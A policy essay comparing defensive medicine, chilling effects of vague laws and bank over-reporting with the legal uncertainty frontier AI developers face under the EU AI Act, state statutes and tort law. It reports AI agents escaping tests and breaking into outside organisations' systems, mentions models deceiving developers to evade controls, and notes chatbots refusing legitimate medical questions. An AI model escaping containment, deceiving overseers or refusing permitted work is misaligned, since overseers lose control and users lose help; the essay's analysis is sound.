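Defensive care seems to protect doctors. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* describes a study by Jena and colleagues in which doctors who spent more faced fewer malpractice claims in six of seven specialties. In internal medicine, the lowest-spending fifth of doctors, at about $19,000 per hospital stay, had a 1.5% chance of facing a claim over an alleged incident in the following year. For the highest-spending fifth, at about $39,000 per stay, the chance was 0.3%. The extra care may have helped patients too, by preventing some of the injuries that lead to claims, or the doctors who spent more may have been more careful in other ways.

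*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviews 37 studies of liability and the quality of care. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. Results were more divided in obstetrics, where nine studies found no link and seven found limited evidence of one, and for other measures such as safety and patient satisfaction, where seven found no link and five found one in some of their analyses. Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

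Sage and Underhill, in an editorial published alongside the review, largely accept that conclusion but give reasons why the studies might have missed a benefit. In 21 of the 37 studies, researchers measured liability at least partly by the number of claims, the cost of claims or the price of insurance, all of which can rise because doctors are careless. Even if lawsuits make doctors more careful, a town with bad doctors could still have more lawsuits and more injuries than other towns, and a researcher who compared them would miss the improvement. Sage and Underhill also think the review may have been biased towards finding no effect because it grouped these studies with studies of changes in the law, some so subtle that doctors may not have known about them.

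Another problem is that serious medical errors are rare. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) points out that researchers may have to combine many patients and outcomes to detect any effect on error rates. Suppose a surgical error happens to one patient in 1,000, and stronger liability would prevent a tenth of these errors. A study would need about 1.5 million patients under each kind of law to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

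Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, looked at errors that are more common than deaths. Using official indicators of preventable hospital injuries, they compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. Injuries rose after the caps. In a 2015 draft for the University of Chicago Law School's *L&E Workshop*, they wrote of "strong evidence" that patient safety gradually fell, but in the published paper they found increases only in certain non-fatal injuries.

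Black told the trade publisher Relias Media that hospitals make more mistakes after a cap, "but they're not bad enough to kill you". This may be why earlier researchers, who mostly counted deaths, had seen no harm. In the draft, the increase included errors that often lead to lawsuits, such as leaving an object inside a patient, and others that seldom do, such as infections from a tube in a large vein. If that is right, liability had made hospitals more careful in general, rather than just shifting their effort towards the errors that lawyers notice.

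Black mentions another possible explanation, that doctors became more willing to attempt difficult procedures. In that case injuries could rise even if doctors were as careful as before, and some patients might be better off for having had the procedure.

These findings are compatible with those from the military hospitals. Liability may encourage both scans that are unlikely to find anything, which doctors can safely skip, and sponge counts, which surgical teams can't. If so, some of the caution that liability produces is waste and some of it prevents injuries, and cutting liability across the board would reduce both kinds.

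### Raising the standard or raising the penalty

Caps on damages change what a doctor or hospital pays after a breach. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) studied changes in the standard of care required by law. Some states, for example, switched from comparing doctors with others in the same area to comparing them with doctors nationally, which raised the standard wherever local care was poor.

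Frakes and Jena used hospital discharge records and found signs that care improved when the law began to expect better care. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where care had been worse, and included fewer injuries to mothers and fewer preventable complications. Areas where care was already good showed no detectable change. Frakes and Jena found no evidence that care got worse when states adopted caps on damages, or when they changed the standard in ways that arguably tolerated worse care.

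Their result on caps conflicts with Zabinski and Black's. The two pairs of researchers used different records and measures of quality, and it isn't clear which result is more accurate. The finding about standards is simple to explain, because telling doctors to do what good doctors elsewhere already do gives them something specific to copy, while a larger penalty gives them more reason to worry but no guidance on what to change.

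### What doctors are afraid of

Many doctors don't know their actual chance of being held liable, although the economic models assume that people respond to it. Sage and Underhill report that doctors' understanding of the law tends to be incomplete and hardly changes when their actual risk of liability does. Doctors get much of what they believe about lawsuits from rumours, insurance prices and political campaigns.

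Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues found something similar in *Defensive healthcare practice* (2024), a review of 17 studies based on interviews and other accounts from doctors, midwives and nurses. Few of them spoke about a lawsuit of their own. They described a general sense of being at risk, which was worse when they felt that colleagues or managers would not support them. Some worried more about hurting a patient than about a complaint. In one Danish discussion, a family doctor said it would be terrible to overlook something, and that this had nothing to do with complaints.

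Most of those interviewed thought that defensive medicine was widespread, but they could give few examples of clearly defensive treatments apart from caesareans. They mentioned tests more often, and paperwork most of all. "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself," a midwife in New Zealand said. Some felt that writing things down left them less time for patients. Others saw benefits, because thinking about complaints had led them to explain treatments better and take more care over consent.

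Lawsuits were only one reason for the paperwork, since health authorities also demanded records to check performance. Only one of the 17 studies took place in the United States, and ten were about childbirth. Even so, the evidence helps explain why so many doctors report defensive practice while economists measure so little of it. A doctor who spends an hour a day on protective notes may well tell a surveyor that the fear of lawsuits has changed medicine, but the patients may get much the same treatment.

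### How similar doctors are to AI developers

The patient's insurer usually pays for a defensive scan, and the doctor who orders it may even earn a fee. An AI company pays for its own tests, and it loses sales if they delay a release. We should therefore expect AI companies to be less willing than doctors to run expensive tests purely for legal protection. They may be just as willing to produce documents for that purpose, since documents cost much less.

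Who pays for caution may also affect how standards change over time. The survey of neurosurgeons describes how defensive scans become normal practice, so that a doctor who doesn't order one looks careless. Raskolnikov expects tax advice to become less cautious under pressure from clients. AI developers resemble those clients because they pay for their own caution. Their standards could still rise if customers or regulators pushed for it, but the example of medicine isn't a good reason to expect that.

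Doctors are also insured, so a lawsuit rarely ruins them. They still fear lawsuits because being sued is stressful, takes a lot of time and can damage their reputation. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite figures showing that 31% of American doctors have been sued for malpractice, and that more than 70% of those suits led to no payment. Managers at an AI company could be just as worried about a lawsuit that the company could easily afford.

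In other ways a developer is more like a hospital than a doctor. It has lawyers who follow changes in the law, and it can change how hundreds of people work. Sage and Underhill expect liability to improve care more when it falls on hospitals than on doctors, because most serious errors come from how an organisation works rather than one person's carelessness. If they are right, Zabinski and Black's evidence about hospitals is a better guide to AI companies than surveys of surgeons who fear lawsuits.

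Courts judge doctors mainly by what other doctors do. One doctor who orders an extra scan has almost no effect on that custom because there are so many doctors. Frontier AI has few developers and no settled custom. If one developer pays for a second round of outside tests, a lawyer could soon cite this against the others. That might make the whole industry more careful, or make each company reluctant to go first.

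The lack of a custom also makes it harder to repeat the success Frakes and Jena found. The law improved care in weaker areas by holding doctors there to a standard that others already met. Nobody has yet shown what adequate testing of a frontier model looks like, so a court can't hold less careful developers to that standard. Medicine is a closer comparison for AI products that do some of a doctor's work, such as chatbots that answer medical questions, because courts could at least ask what a competent doctor would have said.

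We can learn much less about catastrophes from medicine. Malpractice usually injures one patient at a time, and insurance can often cover the damages. Even so, researchers need enormous numbers of patients to see whether liability prevents injuries. They can't use this evidence to learn whether liability would prevent a disaster that has never happened and would cost more than the company is worth. The models' prediction that developers will take too little care against such disasters remains untested.

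Most of this research is also about the fear of liability, and much less about unclear law. Apart from Frakes and Jena, the economists mainly compared places or periods that differed in how easily patients could sue or how much money they could win. The doctors in these studies worked under a standard their profession had known for generations. A developer reading a new AI statute has no such experience, and is closer to a doctor who must decide whether a patient is ill enough to qualify for a vague exception to an abortion ban.

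## What happens when vague law governs speech, reporting and urgent decisions?

A Texas doctor who ends a pregnancy can go to prison for life if a court decides that the patient wasn't ill enough to qualify for the exception in the state's abortion ban. Bank staff must decide which payments are "suspicious", and websites must decide which posts might be illegal. Like the doctor, they learn only afterwards whether a court or regulator agrees. American judges worried about this problem long before anyone tried to measure it.

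### Laws too vague to enforce

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts can strike down a law because ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits. A standard statement of the doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). The case began when about 200 people demonstrated beside an Illinois high school over its treatment of Black students. Police arrested 40 of them, and a court fined Richard Grayned $25 under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session.

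The judges objected to vague laws for three reasons. Such laws can trap people who had no fair warning. They leave police, judges and juries to make policy case by case, which makes discrimination easier. And when vague laws affect speech, people steer "far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if they knew where it began. The last objection amounts to a prediction of overcompliance, though the judges supported it only by citing earlier cases.

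Grayned still lost his challenge to the noise ordinance. The judges thought the question was close, but Illinois courts had read similar words to cover only imminent trouble, and it is fairly easy to tell whether noise has disrupted a class. A year earlier, the Court had rejected a Cincinnati ordinance that banned groups on the sidewalk from "annoying" passers-by, because people could not know in advance what others would find annoying.

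Few business regulations fail this test. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted more vagueness in economic regulation, and in laws with civil rather than criminal penalties. A duty to take "reasonable" care with an AI model would probably pass. But a law that courts would enforce can still be unclear enough to change how people behave.

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, explained that even people who have done nothing wrong might keep quiet because courts make mistakes. A newspaper can lose a libel suit over a true story about a businessman because the jury doesn't believe its witness. The less certain the outcome and the worse the punishment, the more true stories go unpublished. Schauer thought it worse for the law to suppress lawful speech by mistake than to let some unlawful speech through, so he wanted legal rules to favour the speaker.

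Suppose the story would earn the newspaper $20,000, but the paper has a 3% chance of wrongly losing a $1 million suit over it. The expected loss is $30,000, so the paper drops the story, even if warning readers about the businessman would have saved them far more than that.

### Takedowns and Wikipedia

A website that hosts other people's posts has even less reason to take a risk, since a single post earns it almost nothing. In 2011, Rishabh Dara studied how websites respond to complaints, in a test for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group. New Indian rules gave websites 36 hours to act on complaints about content that was, for example, "grossly harmful" or "disparaging", or they could lose their protection from liability. Dara sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven companies, and six removed more than the rules required.

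Dara knew that the complaints were flawed, so he didn't have to rely on the companies' own accounts of their mistakes. But he tested only seven companies and didn't compare them with companies that faced clearer rules. Some may have removed content simply because checking the complaint would have cost more than the content was worth to them, and would have done the same under a clearer law.

In a well-known study of chilling effects, Jonathon Penney compared how often people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of the US government's online surveillance. Views fell. This is better evidence than a survey because it records what people did. However, no law, vague or otherwise, prohibited reading the articles, so the study is about the fear of being watched.

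In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) distinguishes fear of legal harm from fear of losing privacy. He thinks theories based on fear have limits, and that people also hold back to conform to what others seem to expect. If he is right, a bank's staff might report a customer partly because they believe other banks would.

### Banks that report too much

American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals get round this clear rule by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, so since 1996 banks have also had to report any activity they consider suspicious. According to *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), the authorities left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that criminals couldn't learn what to avoid and banks would have to keep improving their methods.

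A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report a payment that later turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts argues that large fines can therefore make banks report so much that their reports become useless.

In his model, a bank can pay to check each payment, and the check either raises a warning or doesn't. Investigators see only whether the bank filed a report, not how worried it was. A bank will report a payment that raised no warning if

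q × I × F > c,

where q is the chance that the payment is laundering anyway, I the chance that investigators uncover laundering in a payment the bank didn't report, F the fine, and c the cost of filing.

Suppose one payment in 100 is laundering and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. About 8% of the payments that raise a warning are laundering, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. If a report costs $100 to file and investigators uncover 1% of unreported laundering, the bank will start reporting every payment once the fine for not reporting laundering exceeds about $9 million.

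Takáts assumes that investigators put more effort into payments that are more likely to be laundering. With a moderate fine, the bank reports only the 11% of payments that raised a warning, and investigators catch about 67% of all laundering. If the bank reports everything, its reports no longer help investigators choose where to look, and they catch about 9%. They also catch about 9% if the fine is so small that the bank doesn't check payments at all.

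The model also implies that the best fine is *lower* when laundering does more harm. Investigators look harder for serious crimes, so they are more likely to discover what a bank failed to report. A smaller fine is then enough to make the bank report everything.

Takáts compared the model with American data. The fines that the Treasury agency FinCEN imposed for failing to file these reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN worried that banks had come to see filing more reports as the way to stay out of trouble, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

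These figures fit the model but are weak evidence for it. They are national totals for a few years, and the attacks of September 2001 could have changed what prosecutors worked on. The fines also rose while the definition of "suspicious" stayed vague, so the data can't show how much the vagueness mattered.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the number of reports filed by banks and other businesses at 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. It also gives a reason to think that surplus reports do less damage than Takáts feared. Of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal division opened that year, only 11.7% began with such a report, but in 88.6% the main suspect already appeared in at least one. In Takáts's model, reports are useful only as warnings, whereas real investigators can also search old reports after a name comes up somewhere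 else.

US officials nevertheless want fewer useless reports. When FinCEN told banks in October 2025 that they could skip some of this work, a Treasury official said reports shouldn't be "overwhelming the system with noise", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*.

### Evidence from Italian banks

Some of the best evidence against Takáts's theory comes from Italy. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected. They compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at similar banks that weren't inspected. Inspections led banks to file about 18% more reports, mainly when the inspectors followed up with a reprimand or stronger action.

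The Italian authorities rate the risk of every report they receive, and by their ratings low-risk and high-risk reports from those banks increased by similar amounts. This suggests the banks were not crying wolf, since most of the extra reports would then have been worthless. A later version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), also examined what investigators did with the reports and again found that the increase included useful ones.

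In the banks' own ratings, high-risk reports rose by 17% after an inspection and low-risk reports by 7%. The authorities' ratings didn't show this shift. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have believed they were finding riskier payments, or may have wanted to look as if they were.

Inspections make enforcement stricter but don't make the law vaguer. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examines something closer to a change in vagueness. Until 2009, Italian banks identified suspicious payments using a uniform set of criteria. After that, they had to judge the risk themselves, so a standard had largely replaced a rule.

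Using data from 2009 to 2012, dalla Pellegrina and colleagues concluded that bankers probably did cry wolf after the change. Needless reports seem to have increased, but banks also seem to have missed less laundering. The finding about missed laundering depends on a theoretical model, since nobody can count undetected laundering. Both Italian findings could be right. Bankers may have filed too many reports when the standard was new, and inspectors may later have pushed the more careless banks to file reports they should already have been filing.

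### Pregnancy complications in Texas

In September 2021, a Texas law known as SB 8 banned abortion once a doctor could detect cardiac activity, at about six weeks, and let private citizens enforce the ban by suing. A near-total ban with criminal penalties followed in August 2022. Both laws had exceptions for medical emergencies, but doctors found it hard to tell how ill a patient had to be to qualify.

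The problem is especially hard when a patient's waters break long before the fetus could survive. Doctors would normally offer to end the pregnancy, because waiting can lead to a dangerous infection. But the fetus may still have a heartbeat, and the patient may not be ill yet.

*Maternal morbidity and fetal outcomes among pregnant women at 22 weeks' gestation* (Nambiar, Patel and Santiago-Munoz, 2022) describes 28 patients with complications of this kind at two Dallas hospitals after SB 8. Of these patients, 57% developed serious health problems, and one needed a hysterectomy. In earlier research from states without such a law, the rate was 33% among similar patients who ended the pregnancy immediately.

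With only 28 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to just over 70%. The comparison patients were also treated by different doctors in different hospitals, which might explain part of the gap. The study is good evidence that waiting was dangerous, but a poor basis for estimating how many patients the delays harmed across Texas.

Larger studies found similar results. ProPublica, a news organisation, analysed hospital records of women who lost a pregnancy in the second trimester. Axios' *Texas abortion ban linked to higher sepsis risk after pregnancy loss* (2025) reports that their rate of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose by 55% to 4.5% in the nine quarters after the law took effect, or about 16 extra cases per 1,000 women. PRB's *Texas abortion ban linked to rise in severe complications from pregnancy loss* describes a study by Amanda Nagle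 and colleagues, who found that blood transfusions during pregnancy loss were 15% above the expected level between July 2022 and September 2023.

ProPublica found a dramatic rise in sepsis among patients whose fetus may still have had a heartbeat when they reached hospital. This makes it less likely that Texas hospitals had just become worse at treating infections, because the abortion ban didn't stop doctors from treating a woman whose fetus had already died. The evidence about deaths is weaker. ProPublica counted 120 women who died in hospital during or soon after pregnancy in 2022 and 2023, but couldn't tell whether the ban had contributed to their deaths.

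Hospitals may have added to their doctors' caution. In *When Lawmakers Make Medical Decisions, Patients and Providers Suffer*, the researcher Gyuras says institutions often read abortion laws "even more conservatively than they are written". A hospital gains very little from a bold reading of the law and could lose a doctor to prison, whereas the companies in Raskolnikov's account of tax advice save money when such a reading succeeds.

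Texas has since tried to make the exceptions clearer. A 2023 law gave doctors a legal defence when they treat a patient whose waters have broken too early or whose pregnancy is outside the womb. The Life of the Mother Act of 2025 specified that doctors don't have to wait until the danger is imminent. ProPublica's sepsis figures end in 2023, too early to show whether either law helped. The 2025 act clarified the exception but left the severe penalties in place. So if later figures showed that sepsis fell among patients whose fetus still had a heartbeat, but not among others, vagueness would be a likely cause of the earlier rise.

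### Is vagueness really to blame?

Much of the evidence for chilling effects comes from people describing their own fears. KERA News (2023) reports on a study in which 50 doctors in states with abortion bans said patients had worse outcomes because doctors were worried about the law. Doctors with bad experiences were probably more willing to talk, so their accounts can explain how delays happen but not how often. *Abortion access and medically complex pregnancies* is a little stronger because the researchers interviewed 25 Texas clinicians before SB 8 and 25 afterwards. Hospital records, Dara's complaints and the Italian ratings don't rely on self-report.

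A more difficult objection is that vague laws often come with severe penalties. Within a year, Texas banned a treatment, left the exceptions unclear, and threatened doctors with ruinous penalties. Some of the patients who developed sepsis may not have qualified for an exception until they were very ill. If so, their doctors were doing only what the law required, and a clear ban would have caused the same harm.

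One comparison suggests that penalties matter a great deal. Gara and colleagues describe a study by Unger and van Waarden of what happened when the Netherlands and the United States, like Italy, replaced fixed reporting criteria with judgements of risk. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on educating banks. In the United States, where supervisors preferred harsh sanctions, banks filed more reports, but the reports became no more informative. The two countries' banking systems differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive. The result fits the economic models, in which an unclear standard leads to too much caution only if the penalty for a breach is severe enough.

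In the cases with the most evidence of overcaution, the penalties for too little caution are much heavier than those for too much. A bank is penalized for missing a criminal but not for reporting an innocent customer, and a website risks a lawsuit over a post it keeps but seldom over one it removes. A Texas doctor might face a malpractice suit for waiting too long, but could go to prison for intervening too early. Most of the harm from this caution also falls on other people, such as investigators with too many reports, users whose posts disappear and patients with infections. Doctors and websites are under even more pressure to be cautious because they can't wait for a court to tell them what the law means.

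AI developers face similar incentives when caution has little downside for them. A chatbot's refusal to answer a legitimate medical question does the developer almost no harm, while a harmful answer could lead to a lawsuit. A duty to report AI incidents could also produce large numbers of trivial reports if regulators punished only failures to report.

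## Which AI rules are unclear, and in what way?

How much AI developers resemble these doctors and bankers depends on the rules they face. In December 2026, a frontier developer has to deal with the European Union's AI Act, new statutes in California, New York and Illinois, and ordinary American law on negligence and defective products. Key terms in the AI Act are still unsettled, and nobody knows how firmly officials will enforce it. The state statutes are easier to follow, but Congress could override them. Negligence law is vaguer than any of these statutes, but it is unlikely to be repealed.

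### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Anyone who puts such a model on the market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity.

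It is fairly easy to tell which models have these extra duties. Under guidelines from the Commission, the EU's executive, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may count as posing systemic risk. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects litigation over which models are general enough. That matters to a company that makes a specialised image generator, but a frontier developer has little room to argue that its models are not general-purpose.

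The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is unclear. The Act defines it partly as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which *Top 10 impacts of EU AI Act obligations for general-purpose models* calls apparently circular. The rest of the definition mentions foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", which excludes very little.

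The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission endorsed in 2025, narrows this down. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine four hazards: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Commission's examples include threats to fundamental rights. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The company with the model that finds software flaws would know that it had to test the model's hacking skills, but not how hard its safeguards had to be to bypass.

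Signing the Code gives a developer some protection, but not a full safe harbour. Article 55 lets developers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while following a European harmonised standard, once one exists, will give them a presumption of compliance. A developer that hasn't signed, such as Meta, can use "alternative adequate means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but must persuade the Commission that they are adequate. The Commission's guidelines indicate how officials read the Act, but they are not binding, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) points out, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

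The term "serious incident" has a similar gap. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the guidelines borrow the Act's definition for AI systems, which covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers incident reports for high-risk systems, but not the separate duty on general-purpose models.

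The Code sets reporting deadlines, from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The Commission has also published a reporting template and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It is still unclear whether near misses must be reported. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and engineers stop it before it damages anything, regulators would surely want to know, but the event may not fit the definition of a serious incident.

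### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use their most capable models internally for months before selling them, or never sell them. For frontier safety, the Act's most important open question is probably whether it applies to such models. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research finds that they are "not obviously" within its scope, but sets out at least four readings that might bring them in. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* says the Act generally doesn't apply as long as the model isn't essential for providing a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. But if a developer uses an unreleased model to write much of the code for the next model it will sell, lawyers could argue at length about whether the unreleased model was "essential".

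In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026) reports in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a research model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Anthropic disclosed that month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

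Lawyers quickly disagreed with the Commission's critics and with one another about what the Act required. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), some argue that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". If an agent hacks a real company during a test, the test has affected the real world. But it may not count as real-world testing, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, because nobody intended the hack. A lawyer for the Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use.

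### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

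*Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The duties on general-purpose models therefore stayed in place, and a frontier developer can't cite the Omnibus as a reason to delay complying with them. The developer may still have learned from the Omnibus that European deadlines can move.

### How firmly will the EU enforce the Act?

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. Companies can be fined for withholding information or giving misleading answers. According to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also restrict a model's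 access to the European market.

A developer that misreads an unclear term in good faith may still be fined. The Commission has to find that the company broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", but EU competition law uses the same words, and in 2013 the Court of Justice held in *Schenker* that a company couldn't avoid a fine merely because its lawyers had approved its conduct. Fines under the AI Act do at least depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account. In the economic models, overcompliance is less likely when penalties rise gradually with the breach than when a large penalty applies all at once.

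The AI Office has a small staff to enforce the rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 employees in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees, subject to the 2027 budget. The advocacy group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

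The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission said more than 30 companies had received requests, and a spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). A request for information can lead to a formal investigation but is not itself a formal investigation.

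OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their escaped agents. Constantin reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still seeking details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

It is hard to predict what officials will do with the answers, partly because they face opposing advice about priorities. Chloé Touzet of the safety group SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against devoting all resources to cyberattacks and loss of control. The US government may also retaliate.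 After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" their own safety frameworks. Much of a developer's legal duty therefore depends on how it words its framework. A developer can break the law by testing for only 19 days if its framework promises 20, whereas a promise to test "as appropriate" commits it to little.

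SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", outside a test designed to provoke the deception. SB 53 is much clearer than the AI Act on in-house models because it expressly requires large developers to address the risks of using their models internally.

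New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It dropped its original ban on "unreasonable risk" and now closely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. In the version the legislature first passed, the 72 hours began once a developer had "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. Engineers who notice something odd on Monday and understand it on Friday could disagree about when they had enough facts.

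These laws may be delayed or replaced. Colorado's 2024 act, which mostly concerned AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, required "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and replaced it in May, so the original duty never took effect. A company that had spent two years preparing for it wasted some of that work and would have saved money by waiting.

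The president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so his task force has to persuade courts to strike them down. Congress could override them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, the current attempt to limit state rules, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the congressional term ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, as Uuk notes, so any new version will need their support. For now, a developer planning its 2027 budget has to assume that the state laws will apply.

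### What does a chatbot maker owe its users?

Under American negligence law, an industry can't set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most of their competitors also lacked them. A frontier developer that tests as much as its rivals could still be found negligent.

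A company can also be liable for a defective product, sometimes even if it took reasonable care, but courts have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which other judges don't have to follow.

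*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions in a California state court. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death, and are suing for negligence and defective design. OpenAI has denied responsibility and argued that he misused the product and bypassed its safeguards. A court would have to decide how far a developer must anticipate such misuse, and whether ChatGPT caused the death. Developers may learn a good deal from the answers about their duties to vulnerable users, but much less about what they owe the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease.

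Under a new EU directive, software, including AI, counts as a product. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. National courts will still have to decide when a chatbot lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

### Where the law is clear

Much of what these laws require is clear. A frontier developer can tell that its largest models fall under the AI Act and SB 53, that it must publish a safety framework in California, and that it must not mislead officials. It also knows which four hazards the Code covers. It can't argue in a Californian court that nobody is liable because the AI acted on its own, since a separate state law has ruled out that defence since January 2026.

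A company therefore deserves little sympathy if it claims it can't tell whether it has to assess the risk of cyberattacks. It has a better case if it complains that the rules are unclear about in-house models, near misses or how much testing is enough. Some complaints are about cost rather than uncertainty. Bertuzzi reports the industry's argument that the AI Act makes companies spend money on lawyers instead of engineers, which could be just as true of a clear law.

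| Rule | Main unclear term | Who decides | Maximum penalty | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Systemic risk", "serious incident", in-house use | Commission, then Court of Justice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partial: developers may rely on the Code of Practice |
| California SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" catastrophic risk | Attorney general and courts | $1 million per violation | Limited: reasonable statements made in good faith |
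| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | When the 72 hours for reporting begin | Attorney general and courts | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No general one |
| Illinois frontier law | Depth of the annual audit | Attorney general and courts | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No general one |
| American negligence law | "Reasonable care" | Judges and juries | No general limit on damages | None: following industry custom helps but isn't enough |
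| American product liability | Whether a chatbot is a "product", and when it is defective | Judges and juries | No general limit on damages | No general one |
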